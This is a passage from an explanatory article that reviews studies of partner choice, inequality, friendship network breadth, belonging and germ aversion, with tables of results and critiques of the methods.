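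If both partners contribute everything, two rich, productive players earn 127.5 units each, two poor, unproductive players earn 32.5 each, and players in a mixed pair earn 80 each. A poor, unproductive player who contributes everything gives their partner about 16 units. A rich, productive player could give as much by contributing a quarter of what they have.

In half of the groups, everyone played equally often with each type. In the others, players ranked the types before every round, and the software tried to match people who wanted each other's type. Rich, productive players received 65 per cent of all first choices. They mostly chose one another, and played together in 73 per cent of their rounds. Poor, unproductive players played with their own type in 67 per cent of rounds, although they ranked it first in only 17 per cent.

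Partner choice greatly increased inequality. The table gives the two extreme types' shares of what the joint pots produced, along with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything:

| | Rich, productive players' share (per cent) | Poor, unproductive players' share (per cent) | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units received at the start | 38 | 12 | 0.25 |
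| Earnings with assigned partners | 34 | 20 | 0.24 |
| Earnings with partner choice | 52 | 9 | 0.44 |

Sorting explains only part of this. If everyone contributed the same fraction of their units and played only with their own type, the rich, productive players would receive 42.5 per cent. Their larger share suggests that they also cooperated more with one another than other pairs did. On average, people contributed 71 per cent of their units when they had a rich, productive partner, and 51 per cent when they had a poor, unproductive one.

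In a supplementary analysis, Stallen and colleagues found that when rich, productive players played with someone of another type, they contributed about 23 percentage points less than other partners did. This may be one reason the other types gradually stopped ranking them first.

Stallen and colleagues found no clear difference in total earnings between assigned partners and partner choice. Cooperation declined with assigned partners. With partner choice, it showed no clear decline overall, but it rose in the five groups from an online recruitment platform and fell in the 16 from Leiden University.

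Players chose partners knowing only their type, not how any individual had behaved. A generous poor player therefore could not earn a good reputation the way they might in a small community. Still, in *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (2022), an experiment with 1,080 participants, people also sought wealthier partners and made more costly efforts to keep them.

### Friends in mobile and settled places

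None of these games makes players divide a fixed amount of effort between close and distant partners. Oishi and Kesebir (2012), in *Optimal Social-Networking Strategy Is a Function of Socioeconomic Conditions*, studied a problem closer to the one in the models. They reasoned that having many friends helps when friends often move away, because no single loss matters much, but that a wide circle becomes a burden in hard times, when friends need more help. Sutcliffe and colleagues' simulation included a similar burden, because allies might ask for help in a fight.

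Oishi and Kesebir first simulated people with different numbers of friends at different levels of closeness. Having many shallow friendships worked better when friends were likely to move away, whatever the state of the economy, while having a few deep ones worked better when friends were likely to stay and the economy was unstable.

They then surveyed 247 Americans. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Too Big or Just Right?*, participants imagined that their time, energy and money came to 60 points and divided these among very close, close and distant friends. They also reported their life satisfaction and their positive and negative emotions. Oishi and Kesebir used census data to find out how often people moved in each participant's zip code and how much families there earned. The table shows which kind of network went with greater wellbeing:

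| | People often move | People tend to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-income area | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
| Higher-income area | Broad and shallow | Broad and shallow |

The survey's results in lower-income areas fit the central assumption of social bet-hedging, that weaker ties become more valuable when partners are likely to disappear. But a poor area doesn't necessarily have an unstable economy, and frequent moves in a zip code don't show that a participant's own friends are leaving. The survey's 247 participants were also spread over four kinds of area, so even an equal split would put only about 60 in each. Happy people may also find it easier to make acquaintances, and sociable people may prefer to live where others come and go.

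The results don't settle the disagreement between Hartman et al. and Aubier and Kokko. A friend's departure resembles the erased memories in Aubier and Kokko's model. But that model favoured focusing because young animals may starve before they can form new ties, whereas the survey covers adults who had already formed friendships and didn't depend on them for food.

Reported wellbeing is also an uncertain guide to fitness, because a circle of friends can make someone happy without affecting how many children they have. In *Infectious disease concerns predict narrow friendship networks*, Choi and Ackerman suggest that wellbeing may signal progress towards goals that mattered in human evolution, but they acknowledge that it isn't such a goal itself.

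People may also learn which kind of network suits where they live. In-Mind's *Always on the Move* describes experiments in which people who thought about a mobile lifestyle worried more about having too few friends and became keener to meet others. Their response was flexible, like that of the macaques after the hurricane. The Association for Psychological Science also notes that people outside the United States don't always view having many friends positively. If children learn such attitudes from the adults around them, mobile and settled communities could develop different kinds of friendship without any genetic difference.

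### How many close relationships are enough

The case for insurance assumes that the first few partners matter most. Malone, Pillow and colleagues (2026), in *A direct test of the belongingness hypothesis*, looked for a similar pattern in people's sense of belonging. They asked 1,737 students in three samples to list everyone very close to them and answer questions about each relationship. They classed a relationship as whole if it met seven criteria, and otherwise as partial. The criteria included contact at least once a week, mostly pleasant interactions, little conflict and concern for each other's welfare.

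In the largest sample, of 872 students, average belonging on a seven-point scale rose with the number of whole relationships:

| Whole relationships | Average belonging |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.21 |
| 1 | 5.57 |
| 2 | 5.84 |
| 3 | 6.02 |
| 4 or more | 6.20 |

The first relationship was associated with an increase of 0.36 points and the third with an increase of 0.18. Malone and colleagues found statistically significant evidence of diminishing returns in two of the three samples. In the remaining sample, a straight line fitted about as well as a curve, although the increase was again much steeper up to three relationships than beyond four.

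This pattern gives some support to the assumption that extra partners bring less and less benefit. Belonging continued to rise slightly beyond three friends, so the pattern doesn't mean that three is the best number. Malone and colleagues chose the cut-offs for their criteria partly based on which best predicted belonging in a pilot sample, which may have strengthened the association.

Students with more partial relationships reported less belonging, but this isn't evidence against weak ties, because participants listed only people they considered very close, not acquaintances. A partial relationship could be with a sibling they rarely saw or a partner they often argued with. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because someone who feels lonely may judge their relationships more harshly.

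### Whether people trade quantity for quality

If people had a strictly fixed amount of time for socialising, those with fewer acquaintances should have more time for close friends. Choi and Ackerman's research allows a partial check of this, because they counted friends in several circles. They ran four main studies, with 2,266 people in total, to find out whether people who worry more about germs have fewer friends. Most of the models leave out the risk of infection from socialising.

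In one study of 323 Americans, participants had on average about two best friends, four close friends, nine casual friends and 14 acquaintances. Those who were more averse to germs had smaller outer circles. For someone with 14 acquaintances, one more point on the germ-aversion scale corresponded to about three fewer acquaintances. There was no clear difference in the number of best friends, so more germ-averse people didn't seem to make up for having fewer acquaintances by having more best friends. They may have spent more time with each best friend, but a count of friends doesn't measure that.

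The association with germ aversion was absent in India and Kenya, and in another American sample it was no longer significant after Choi and Ackerman accounted for extraversion and other personal characteristics. In both American studies, local death rates from infectious disease didn't predict how many friends people had. People's beliefs about the danger of infection seem to matter more than the actual danger, at least as measured by county.

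The 323 Americans also reported how many friends they would ideally have if nothing limited them. On average they wanted 42, compared with the 29 they had, including more best friends, close friends and acquaintances. When Choi and Ackerman asked how many they ought to have given their health circumstances, the total wasn't clearly different from the actual number, but the numbers for the two closest circles were still higher. People don't seem to regard close friends and acquaintances as alternatives when they imagine having no limits. Neither question required them to give up one kind for the other, so the answers don't show which they would choose if they had to.

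*Social exploration*, a theoretical article by Tsang, Barrentine and colleagues, argues that the trade-off applies more to individual decisions than to whole lives. An evening with an old friend is an evening not spent meeting strangers, but people who go out often, like animals that socialise a lot, can do more of both. Some occasions also combine the two, such as dinner with a close friend and the friend's new partner. Surveys that compare people may therefore miss the trade-off, even if everyone faces it when deciding how to spend a particular evening.

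Tsang and colleagues borrow two rules from the theory of how animals search for food. An individual should usually explore a new environment before relying on what it finds, and it should explore more when conditions keep changing. Aubier and Kokko suggested the opposite order for social life. Both could be right in different circumstances, because a person who moves to a new city can usually buy food while getting to know people, but the newborns in Aubier and Kokko's simulation have no such security.
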